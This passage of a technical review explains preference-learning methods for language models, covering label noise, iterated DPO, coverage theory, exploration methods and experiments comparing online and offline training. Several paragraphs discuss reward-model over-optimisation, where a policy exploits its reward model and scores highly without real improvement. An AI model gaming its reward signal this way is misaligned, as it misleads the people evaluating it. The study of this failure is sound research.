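Random labelling errors weaken the training signal without changing its average direction, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. If a share $p$ of labels is flipped, the labeller's average preference between two responses is multiplied by $1 - 2p$, so one wrong label in ten removes a fifth of the signal. At $p = 0.5$ the signal is gone, and above that training pushes the model towards the worse response.

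Fu and Xue flipped one label in ten and also tested higher rates. The table gives win rates over the fine-tuned starting model. The last column shows the third round with their averaged reference, a method they call TPMM-DPO.

| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, averaged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
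| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

This reasoning fits the results at 50 and 70 per cent but doesn't explain the third-round declines at lower rates. With one label in ten flipped, the small third-round fall might be chance, since the test had only 1,000 prompts. On UltraFeedback prompts, however, the win rate fell from 57.4 to 51.1. DPO's weighting factor probably contributes to the declines, since it gives mislabelled pairs more weight once the model has learned the right preference.

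The moving reference can also preserve old errors. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely, but wrong labels in one round make the first twice as likely as the second. In the next round, the labels are correct and each response is preferred half the time. With the original reference, the first response has a higher implicit reward, which doesn't match the new labels, so training restores the balance. If the reference has moved to the latest model, both implicit rewards start at zero, which does match the new labels. Training therefore keeps the 2:1 ratio, and errors in later rounds add to it.

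Fu and Xue call the decline over-optimisation, but it doesn't follow the usual pattern, in which a policy exploits the reward model and scores higher on it. The reward model that supplied the labels before the flips also scored the finished models, and their average score fell from 0.621 to 0.589 in the third round. The averaged reference limits the damage at moderate error rates, but it can't recover a preference that the labels no longer contain.

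### Keeping the labeller up to date

The direct remedy for drift is to collect labels on fresh responses and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of DPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions per round. The reward models became more robust, and the gold model scored the policy's responses higher. But most variants gained little after the third round, and every design still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

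Training each new reward model on data from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, such as using only the latest data. In the length example, the latest data alone would teach the reward model that shorter is better and might drive the policy back to answers that are too short. Data from both sides of the peak let a flexible reward model learn where the peak is. Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model each round was the safest choice, although it discards earlier progress. Policies that continued from a previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

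Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models by taking the average or, more cautiously, the lowest score. The scores tend to differ more on unfamiliar responses, so taking the lowest discourages the policy from producing them. Ensembles need no new labels, but they cannot correct an error that all the models share. Models trained on the same short answers, for example, would all learn to reward length. Wolf and colleagues describe the improvements from ensembles in earlier work as limited. Their own ensembles combined reward models from successive rounds, which were trained on different responses, but pooling the data gave the largest gains.

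Fresh human labels are the least tested of these remedies. Wolf and colleagues trace the iterated approach to earlier work, which used it to fix reward models that were unreliable on high-scoring responses, where data had been scarce. But their own experiment used the gold model in place of human judges. Its standards were the same in every round, so the results cannot show whether human judgement stays reliable as a policy learns what people like.

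Any of these labellers can fail while the scores it gives keep rising, so *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends testing the policy independently of the reward model that trained it. It also suggests looking for responses that score unusually high but do poorly on independent checks.

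## What theory says about sampling from the current model

Theorists usually set labelling errors aside, because even a perfect labeller can judge only the responses it receives. They assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward, and study how the choice of responses affects what a model can learn.

### Coverage

*Coverage* describes how well the distribution that produced the data represents the responses of the policy one wants to learn. If the data come from a distribution $\mu$ and the policy of interest is $\pi$, a common measure is the largest ratio between their probabilities:

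$$C = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

A small $C$ means good coverage. If $C = 50$, some response is 50 times as common under $\pi$ as in the data. If $\pi$ can write a response that the data can never contain, $C$ is infinite.

In the example with A, B and C, the reference model's probabilities are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and the RLHF optimum's are 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18. The largest ratio of optimum to reference probability is 4.7, for A, so data sampled from the reference model cover the optimum well. A dataset that compares only A with B does not cover it at all, because the optimum produces C 18 per cent of the time.

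The ratio limits how much an error can grow when the model moves away from the data. Suppose a learned reward has an average squared error of 0.01 on the data. Under a policy with $C = 50$, the average squared error can be as high as 0.5, because the policy may put more probability on the responses where the reward is wrong.

### Which responses the data must cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to compare offline DPO with RLHF. Both methods start from the same fixed comparisons between responses sampled from the reference model. RLHF also samples from the policy during training, but it scores those samples with a reward model fitted to the same comparisons, so it needs no new labels.

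DPO provably needs *global coverage*, a limit on the ratio of a policy's probability for any response to the reference model's. The limit must hold for every possible policy, including one that always writes the same response, so the reference model must give every response at least some minimum probability. In the three-response example the minimum is 0.10, so the global constant is 10. For real text the constant is far larger. If the reference model gives each token of a 500-token response a probability of 0.1, the whole response has a probability of $10^{-500}$ and the constant is at least $10^{500}$.

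Their counterexample has a response that the reference model never writes. Suppose the reference model writes A 25 per cent of the time, B 75 per cent and C never, and A's reward is $\ln 4$ higher than B's. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes A and B in the ratio 4:3, or 57 and 43 per cent of the time. Another policy writes A 51.7 per cent of the time, B 38.8 per cent and C 9.5 per cent. The ratio of A to B is the same, so the DPO loss is the same too. But the RLHF objective gives this policy an infinite penalty, because it writes something that the reference model never does. (A real language model gives no response a probability of exactly zero. If C had a reference probability of one in a million, the KL divergence would be about 1.2 nats, against 0.23 for the best policy.)

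RLHF avoids this failure if the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$. The policy that maximises the objective must do at least as well as the reference model, which has no penalty. Its gain in reward therefore has to cover its own penalty:

$$\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\hat r] \;\le\; 2R'$$

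The trained policy thus stays within $2R'/\beta$ nats of the reference model, and the data need to cover only the policies within that distance. Song and colleagues call this *local coverage*. If $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the data, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, while RLHF's is at most proportional to $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

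The difference comes from the KL term, which RLHF applies to whatever the policy generates, including C, while DPO applies it only to the responses in the dataset.

How much weaker the local condition is depends on how far the policy may diverge from the reference model. Within a KL divergence of half a nat, a policy can raise the probability of a response from one in a million to 5 per cent, a ratio of about 50,000. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20 nats, and a policy that writes that response every time diverges by only 13.8. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded divergence still allows enormous ratios, so they have to assume that the local constant is reasonably small. Their theorem explains the advantage of online methods only if training rarely leads to policies that favour such improbable text.

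The theorem also concerns RLHF with a bounded reward model, and its proof does not extend to online DPO. The same reasoning plausibly applies, because when both responses in a pair come from the current model, the expected DPO gradient contains a similar penalty as long as the implicit rewards stay close together.

### Adding the missing penalty to offline DPO

If the trouble with offline DPO is that its penalty ignores what the model writes, one remedy is to add a penalty that doesn't. *Hybrid preference optimisation* (HyPO), which Song and colleagues propose, keeps the fixed pairs and adds a KL term estimated on fresh responses:

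$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

At each step of HyPO, the model writes some responses, and HyPO compares their probabilities under the model and the reference model. These responses need no labels, but generating them still takes compute.

In the three-response example with comparisons of A and B only, many policies minimise the DPO loss, including one that writes C 93 per cent of the time. With a small $\lambda$, HyPO picks the minimiser closest to the reference model, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.65. The extra term rules out the extreme policy, but the probability of C, the worst response, still rises from 0.60 to 0.65 because no comparison includes it.

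Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with three runs per method and GPT-4 as judge, and on general instructions.

| Test | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1.4B: win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 1.4B: KL from reference | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B: win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B: KL from reference | 69.0 | 49.0 |
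| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| MT-bench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.75 | 8.09 |

Before training, the Llama model scored 26.0 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.10 on MT-bench, so HyPO mainly kept the MT-bench score from falling. Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers for these two tests. HyPO still did worse than full online RLHF on the summaries. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory may not explain all of online RLHF's gains, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

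### Coverage of features

Measuring coverage by whole responses is too strict for a neural network, which can learn about one response from comparisons of others. Suppose each response has a single feature equal to its reward. Three responses have features of 0, 1 and 3, and the reference model writes each a third of the time. The dataset compares only the first two. If training can change only the weight the policy gives this feature, the policy learns a weight of 1 from those comparisons. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities of the three responses become 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84.

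Training has moved the model to the best response, which was not in the data, and has made both responses in the data less probable. Song and colleagues proved that DPO can behave this way, so a fall in the probability of both responses can be desirable. The good outcome depends on the reward following the same straight line beyond the data. If reward peaked at a feature value of 2, the same training could move the model to a bad response.

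Kim and colleagues therefore define coverage by how much the features vary. They compare the variation among the sampling policy's responses with the variation among those of the target policy, which is the optimum of the RLHF objective. They measure coverage in the direction where the sampling policy's variation is smallest relative to the target policy's.

With only two possible responses, coverage $C$ is the share of informative pairs under the target divided by the share under the sampling policy. A pair is informative only if it contains both responses, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$ if one of them has probability $p$. If the target produces the two responses equally often, half of its pairs are informative. If the starting model produces one of them once in 10,000 samples, 0.02 per cent of its pairs are informative, so $C$ is about 2,500.

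### How coverage improves during training

Suppose a first batch of comparisons is large enough to raise the rare response's probability to 10 per cent. Then 18 per cent of new pairs are informative and $C$ falls to 2.8. Each new pair is about 900 times as likely to be informative as one from the starting model, so the next update can be more accurate. A learner with a fixed sampler would keep receiving informative pairs at the original rate.

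Kim and colleagues proved a general version for their batched on-policy DPO with a fixed reference, in which each round uses $n$ new pairs. Let $r_k$ be a limit on the distance between the policy's parameters and the target's after $k$ rounds, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance $r$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, one round gives

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

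As the policy approaches the target, $C(r_k)$ falls towards 1, so a batch of the same size brings the policy closer to the target than it could at the start. But the first batch has to be large enough to start this process, and the guarantee does not apply if $n$ is much smaller than the initial coverage $C$.

To reach a distance of $\varepsilon$ from an initial distance of up to $R$, the numbers of comparisons are

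$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon} \cdot \max\left(C,\; \frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

The offline figure is a lower bound for any method that samples only from the starting model, so a better loss function cannot improve on it in the worst case. The on-policy figure is the number of rounds times the batch size.

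If $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and we ignore the constants, offline learning needs $10{,}000/0.01 = 1{,}000{,}000$ comparisons. For on-policy learning, $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ is only 2,500, so a batch of 10,000 is enough, and $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$ rounds bring the total to about 39,000. For a tenfold smaller error, offline learning needs 100 million comparisons. On-policy learning needs six or seven rounds with batches of 250,000, or about 1.6 million comparisons in total.

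These figures show how the requirements grow, but they aren't estimates of how much data a developer should collect. Under the usual assumption that rewards are bounded, the constant in the theorem is about 2,800, even before including the factors that depend on the number of features. The formula also favours long rounds with a few refreshes, which is closer to iterative DPO than to refreshing at every update. That fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that semi-online training did about as well as fully online training.

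The offline bound gives no special advantage to the model's own responses. Kim and colleagues note that if another model wrote the data, the bound uses that model's coverage of the target instead of the starting model's. If that model had $C = 100$, the offline requirement would fall to 10,000 comparisons, fewer than the 39,000 needed on-policy. In this theory, sampling from the current model helps because its coverage improves, and outside data with good coverage from the start could do as well or better.

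### What the proof assumes, and what the experiments show

The proof assumes *linear softmax policies*, in which each response has fixed features and training changes only their weights. A language model's features, by contrast, change as it trains. Some choice of weights must be able to produce the target policy, and that policy's responses must vary in every feature direction. The labels must follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the true reward. They may disagree at random, but if the labeller has the wrong preferences, the policy converges to those. Each round must reach the exact minimum of its loss. The proof measures error as a distance between parameters, which gives little direct information about win rates.

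Kim and colleagues then tested on-policy DPO on language models. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts over five rounds, using a larger reward model to label the pairs. As a control, they trained for five passes on the first round's pairs. Across five runs of each, the on-policy models improved much more than the controls, which stopped improving after the first pass and then got worse.

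Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 41.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 after three offline passes and 45.4 per cent after three on-policy rounds. The two versions scored similarly on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and each did better on three.

Both results agree with the theory, but neither shows that coverage caused the difference, because nobody measured coverage in these runs. The theory also compares methods by their total number of labels, but the control on summaries reused one set of comparisons while the on-policy model received five. A fairer test would give the offline model five times as many pairs from the starting model. Tang and colleagues' experiments are also evidence that coverage is not the whole explanation.

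### Responses that never turn up

Coverage can improve only after the first informative comparisons arrive. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a probability of one in a million. After 60,000 sampled pairs, or 120,000 responses, the chance that it has never appeared is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{120{,}000} \approx 0.89$$

A response that the model writes one time in a million has an even chance of appearing at least once in about 347,000 sampled pairs. Probabilities this small are ordinary in long responses. For example, a solution with three unusual steps, each of which the model takes one time in a hundred, has a probability of one in a million.

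Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, turned this problem into a lower bound for online DPO. Their example has one prompt and two responses, an ordinary one with a reward of 0.5 and a better one with a reward of 1. The starting model writes the better one with probability $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$. Almost every sampled pair therefore contains the ordinary response twice and gives no training signal. The proof shows that for up to

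$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

pairs there is a constant chance that online DPO learns nothing. With $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 134,000 pairs. Halving $\beta$ raises it to 36 billion. Iterative and offline DPO have the same limit.

The bound depends on $\beta$ because rare responses matter only when the penalty is weak. With $\beta = 1$, a reward advantage of one point makes a response only 2.7 times as probable relative to the alternatives, so a one-in-a-million response should stay rare. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, so the optimal policy would produce that response almost every time. If a developer sets a low $\beta$ to allow large changes, sampling may not find the optimal policy.

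This agrees with Kim and colleagues, whose on-policy bound still contains $C$. With on-policy sampling, poor coverage sets training back once instead of repeatedly. The loss of variety in online training on mathematics can make that setback larger, because a response that starts out rare may become rarer before anyone has judged it.

### Methods that explore deliberately

Xie and colleagues designed *exploratory preference optimisation* (XPO) to look for such responses. It adds one term to the DPO loss:

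$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{XPO}} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \alpha \sum_{i} \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

The responses $\tilde y_i$ come from the reference model, and each pair compares one of them with a response from the current policy. Because training minimises the sum, the new term lowers the probability of the reference model's responses. On average this increases $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. The DPO term still fits the policy to the comparisons collected so far, so the probability tends to move to responses that those comparisons do not rule out.

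Reinforcement learning researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner tries an untested option as if it were good, and the next label shows whether it is. In the example with two responses, the first pair almost certainly contains the ordinary response twice, so every policy has the same DPO loss on it. The extra term breaks the tie in favour of a policy that writes the ordinary response less often, and that policy soon samples the better response.

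The number of comparisons XPO needs no longer depends on how well the starting model covers the target, but on *coverability*, the best coverage that any single distribution could give of all the policies under consideration. Coverability is at most 2 in the proof of the lower bound, which considers only two policies, the starting model and the optimum. A language model can represent vastly more policies, and most responses that nobody has compared are nonsense. The extra term does not distinguish a new idea from gibberish, so XPO relies on the network to generalise sensibly from the comparisons it has. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a loss that may have many local minima.

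Xie and colleagues tested XPO over three rounds on a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

The gains over iterative DPO on the two chat benchmarks are 2.0 and 2.3 points, but Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with another random seed can change these win rates by 3 or 4 points. Unlike the main algorithm, the experiment also drew both responses in each pair from the current policy, which they explain can, in theory, stop the method from exploring properly. The results are encouraging but do not establish that the exploration term helped.

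Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) studied how the choice of pairs affects training speed in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*. The DPO gradient depends on the difference between the labeller's preference probability and the one calculated from the implicit rewards. Because the sigmoid curve flattens as the margin between the two rewards grows, the same error in reward produces a smaller correction when one response is clearly better. At a margin of 1, the curve is 21 per cent less steep than at zero. Shi and colleagues compensate by sampling pairs with large margins more often, so that training corrects all the errors at about the same rate.

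With exact gradients and a separate adjustable score for each response, a mixed sampler greatly speeds up convergence. If training samples all responses equally often, the remaining error after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$. With the mixed sampler, it is at most $0.611^{2^T - 1}$. After five updates, these limits are about 0.07 and 0.0000002. With noisy gradients, which all real training has, the proof shows only that the error falls quickly to roughly the noise level.

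For language models, they combine ordinary on-policy pairs with pairs from two altered versions of the policy:

$$\pi_{\text{ahead}} \propto \pi_\theta^{3/2}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1/2}, \qquad \pi_{\text{behind}} \propto \pi_\theta^{1/2}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}$$

The "ahead" version of the policy exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the "behind" version undoes half of it. At the RLHF optimum in the three-response example, the policy writes A 47 per cent of the time, the "ahead" version 68 per cent and the "behind" version 25 per cent. In practice, both versions are approximated by mixing the two models' scores for each next token.

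The table shows win rates over the starting model after three rounds, on held-out prompts from two datasets and averaged over three runs.

| Where the two responses come from | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| One from the current model, one from the reference | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Both from the current model | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Mixed sampler of Shi and colleagues | 80.7% | 84.4% |

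Most of the gain came from switching to sampling from the current model. The mixed sampler added 2.4 points on one dataset and 0.9 on the other, and the 0.9 is within the variation between runs. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the win rates would not show whether a model had learned to exploit it. The sampler also adds few unseen responses, because a response that is rare under both the policy and the reference model usually remains rare under any such mixture.

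The hybrid method of Kim and colleagues draws half of its pairs from the current policy and half from a *G-optimal design*, a fixed distribution, computed before training, that makes the features vary as evenly as possible in every direction. With this design, two rounds suffice, and the number of comparisons per round grows as $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features, with no term for the starting model's coverage. But computing the design means solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses to every prompt, which is feasible for a small list of options but not for free text. Their main language-model experiments do not include the design.

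*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adds exploration bonuses to a constrained version of DPO, again to remove the dependence on a dataset's coverage.

### Does online DPO expand support?

Online DPO can teach a model to write responses that the starting model almost never produces. Suppose the best response to a prompt needs two unusual choices, each with a probability of one in a thousand. A fixed sample of 20,000 responses from the starting model has only a 2 per cent chance of including a response with both. Online training can find them one at a time. About ten of the first 10,000 responses contain the first choice, and if the labeller prefers those, training might raise that choice's probability to one half. Both choices would then appear together in one response in 2,000, so the next 10,000 responses should include about five with both.

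For a suitable threshold, this counts as support expansion under the definition of Zhao and colleagues. But it works only if the labeller prefers the first choice even without the second. If the first choice has no value alone, as when a program checks only the final answer, training does not favour it. The full response then stays at one in a million unless generalisation from other prompts raises its probability, which the sampling does not ensure.

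In theory, online DPO mainly shifts probability among responses the model can already write. It adds new ones only through intermediate steps that the model can find and the labeller rewards. Deliberate exploration could go further, but the experiments with XPO and altered samplers measured win rates and benchmark scores, and did not test whether the trained models could write good responses that they previously had almost no chance of writing.

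## Experiments on why online training does better

In many of the experiments that favour online training, the labels on fresh pairs come from a reward model fitted to the same comparisons that offline DPO uses, so both methods start from the same evidence about what people prefer. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use the data-processing inequality from information theory to explain why online training's advantage is puzzling. Processing a dataset can lose information about its source but cannot add any. Writing new responses and scoring them with a reward model is a form of processing, so any advantage must come from how online training uses the comparisons.

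In spring 2024, Xu, Fu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO. Their study found that DPO could settle on policies that exploit responses outside its dataset, as Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. PPO consistently beat DPO on benchmarks when it used large batches, rescaled learning signals and a slowly moving reference model. But the two methods have different losses as well as different data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling. In the same study, iterative DPO looked more promising than the offline version. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, also in spring 2024, argued that online methods have the advantage when the responses that the reward model scores highest lie outside the offline data, and saw no clear gain when the data already covered those responses.

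### The same comparisons, used in two ways

The founding controlled study appeared at about the same time. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used four sets of human comparisons, covering summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue, and answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' replies. They trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on the human choices and used it in place of human judges. It relabelled every pair, so the whole experiment used a single standard of quality.

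The offline policies trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policies, Tang and colleagues first fitted a smaller preference model to those pairs, and it then labelled new responses during training. This labeller and the policies all had 770 million parameters. Both methods used the IPO loss, the squared variant of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big]$$

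The loss on a pair is zero when the margin reaches one half. With $\beta = 0.1$, this means that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is about 148 times what it was under the reference model.

Before online or offline training, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on both responses in every pair. This kept the initial mismatch between the model's own text and the offline dataset small. They plotted each policy's quality against its KL divergence from the starting model, so that a method would not look better merely because it had moved the policy further. They measured quality as the win rate against a fixed, strong policy, with the 11-billion-parameter model as judge.

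For both methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model, the usual pattern of over-optimisation. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four tasks. The difference was larger for summaries and helpful dialogue than for the other two tasks. The online policies did better even though the offline policies had more accurate labels. The offline policies' learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths were also chosen by a search, while online training used one fixed setting.

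### Replaying the online data in a different order

Perhaps online training does better because the changing policy produces a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from a full online run, 128,000 in all (4,000 updates of 32 pairs each). They confirmed that training a second copy of the starting model on these pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, apart from small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware. They then trained new copies on the same pairs in random order.

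Shuffling keeps every prompt, response and label, so it doesn't change the dataset's coverage. Yet overall, training on the shuffled data did little better than training on the original offline dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to the online result.

Shuffling changes how closely each pair matches the model that trains on it. In the online run, every pair came from the current policy, whereas in a random order a pair comes from a policy that is on average about 1,300 updates away and is as likely to be later as earlier. Light shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped once the order was mixed enough. This agrees with the finding that semi-online training can match fully online training at moderate sync intervals.

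The design follows earlier reinforcement learning experiments by Ostrovski and colleagues, in which one agent acts and another learns passively from the same stream of experience. The passive agent often does much worse. The shuffled runs suggest that language models have the same problem, although methods such as IPO might have avoided it by keeping the policy near a reference model and not learning from their own estimates of future reward.

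### Better responses did not make better training data

Shuffling also moves some of the weak responses from early in the run to the end of training, where they might do harm. If so, offline training should improve when all the responses are good. Tang and colleagues therefore generated both responses in each pair with the final online policy and had the 11-billion-parameter model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly, and the trained model still performed far worse than the policy that had generated the responses.

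In theory this should not happen. If the data contain every possible response, the best policy under the IPO loss balances a high win rate over the policy that wrote the data with staying close to the starting model, so it should improve on the policy that wrote the data as far as the penalty for moving away from the starting model allows. But the finished policy rarely writes the weaker responses that the starting model still produces, so comparisons of the finished policy's responses do little to train the new policy directly against them. The same problem arose in the example where comparisons of A and B left C, the worst and most common response, untouched.

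Further datasets separated the quality of the responses from their distance to the starting model.

| Who wrote the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, close to the starting model on both sides | Baseline |
| Starting model, and the online policy after 800 updates | Similar to the baseline, with the better of the two depending on the task |
| Online policy after 800 updates, and after 4,000 | Worse |
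| Online policy after 4,000 updates, on both sides | Little improvement on the starting model |

Having at least one response from the starting model mattered more than having a large difference in quality within a pair. Pairing responses from the policies after 800 and 4,000 updates did not help, even though those policies differ considerably. Pairs that include a response from the starting model are partly on-policy when training begins, and Tang and colleagues suggest that they allow one solid step of improvement, like the first stage of an online run. A developer who must use a fixed dataset may therefore do better with ordinary responses from the model being trained than with excellent ones from a model it does not yet resemble.

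### Good judges, poor writers

A policy can also use its implicit reward to classify which of two responses is preferred, and offline training teaches it to do this on the pairs in a fixed dataset. If online training does better only because its separate labeller predicts preferences more accurately, then training the policy to classify more accurately should also improve the responses it generates.

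The labeller was more accurate. On the training comparisons, the separate preference models reached about 70 to 90 per cent accuracy, while offline policies peaked at around 70 per cent. The preference models were also more accurate on responses from the online run, although their accuracy fell as the policy moved away from their training data. Their design gave them an advantage, because they took both responses as input together, whereas a policy scores each one separately.

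The policies that classified best did not write the best responses. On the original comparisons, offline policies classified 60 to 70 per cent correctly, while online policies stayed slightly below 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Yet the online policies' responses had a higher win rate. Among the offline policies, too, accuracy had little relation to win rate.

Tang and colleagues attribute this to the changing training data. When an online policy learns to tell two kinds of response apart, it begins to write fewer of the worse kind, so it must learn to distinguish other kinds in the next batch. It never needs to classify a fixed dataset well. An offline policy trains on the same pairs throughout and can reduce its loss through likelihood displacement. In these experiments, the probability of the dataset's chosen responses fell under every method, but most sharply in offline training.

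The policies were also no better than chance at ranking pairs of their own responses, even after online training. A policy at the theoretical optimum would rank them correctly if the preferences put all responses in a consistent order. So the experiments compare policies still far from the solutions most theory describes.

### Changing the loss and the size of the policy

A loss that lowers the probability of rejected responses might exaggerate the disadvantage of offline data, so Tang and colleagues replaced it with *best-of-2*, which fine-tunes the model on the preferred response in each pair and ignores the other. Online training still did better, except on Chatbot Arena, where the offline version was about as good, and slightly better at higher KL divergences.

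This time, however, training on the shuffled online data did about as well as the original run. The order of the pairs seems to matter much less when training doesn't push down rejected responses, at least over the range of KL divergences that best-of-2 reached. Squeezing is a plausible reason. Shuffled data contain rejected responses from much earlier or later policies, including some responses that the current model would hardly ever write, but best-of-2 never pushes any response down directly. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

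The experiments also included policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, again with the 770-million-parameter labeller. Larger policies reached higher win rates. On two of the three tasks in this experiment, the performance gap between shuffled and original online data narrowed considerably as the policies grew. The disadvantage of ordinary offline data shrank more slowly, and it is unclear whether it would disappear. The larger policies were also trained with smaller batches and fewer updates, so these changes may not be due to size alone.

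The Chatbot Arena results and the best-of-2 experiment limit how far the shuffling result generalises. The models were also small even for 2024, and the evaluation used prompts from the training set. Tang and colleagues used IPO in the main experiments and expect similar results from DPO because earlier work found that the two methods have similar trade-offs. They interpret their results as showing a basic need for on-policy data, which a regularly refreshed dataset can meet as well as a fully online algorithm.

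### When online and offline training should agree

Swamy and colleagues argue that this conclusion doesn't explain the mechanism. They first proved that, under ideal conditions, training a separate reward model has no benefit. Their main assumption is that reward models and policies form equivalent classes, meaning that every reward function the reward model can represent is exactly the implicit reward of some policy, and the reward model can represent every policy's implicit reward.

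DPO fits its implicit reward to the comparisons in the same way as developers fit a separate reward model, so if both methods choose from the same set of candidate reward functions, they find the same best function $\hat r$. Reinforcement learning then finds the optimal policy for $\hat r$. That policy's implicit reward is $\hat r$, up to a constant for each prompt, so it is the same policy that DPO found.

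The result holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage. If the data compare only A with B, for example, a separate reward model learns no more about C than DPO does. But the proof assumes that every optimisation reaches its exact solution and that the policy class contains the best policies. It also doesn't cover the bounded reward model that gave RLHF its advantage in Song and colleagues' theorem, unless the same bound applies to the policy's implicit rewards.

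Swamy and colleagues compared online and offline DPO by training Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The policies and reward models started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same human comparisons. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a pair for DPO. With GPT-4o as judge, the online version beat offline DPO by roughly 10 to 12 points, whether they used all the comparisons or only a fraction. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, and it helped more than another offline pass.

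The experiment's "online" training sampled all the responses once, from the policy at the start of the round. By sync interval, this is a single round of iterative DPO. It can show whether the model's own responses and a reward model's labels help, but not the benefit of refreshing the responses during training.

### Explanations that did not fit

Swamy and colleagues then considered several possible causes. Song and colleagues had argued that offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this probably contributes, but adding the missing penalty did not fully close the gap, and they still found a difference when they used the same form of regularisation in both the online and offline versions.

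Xu and colleagues had suggested that offline methods face a harder optimisation problem. Here, the online and offline versions used the same optimiser and could take the same number of steps, so a better algorithm could not explain the result. Extra labelled responses might still make a solution easier to find even if they add no information, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier although the original clues already determine the answer. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding prompts from the fine-tuning dataset, which nearly tripled the number of training pairs. The win rate hardly changed.

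Online training might also do better because reward models benefit more than policies from the mixture of responses in the human dataset. In a test without that mixture, the fine-tuned starting model generated every training pair and GPT-4o chose the winners. Offline DPO then roughly matched online training from the same starting model. A further online round after offline DPO still helped, so online training can bring some gain without varied data.

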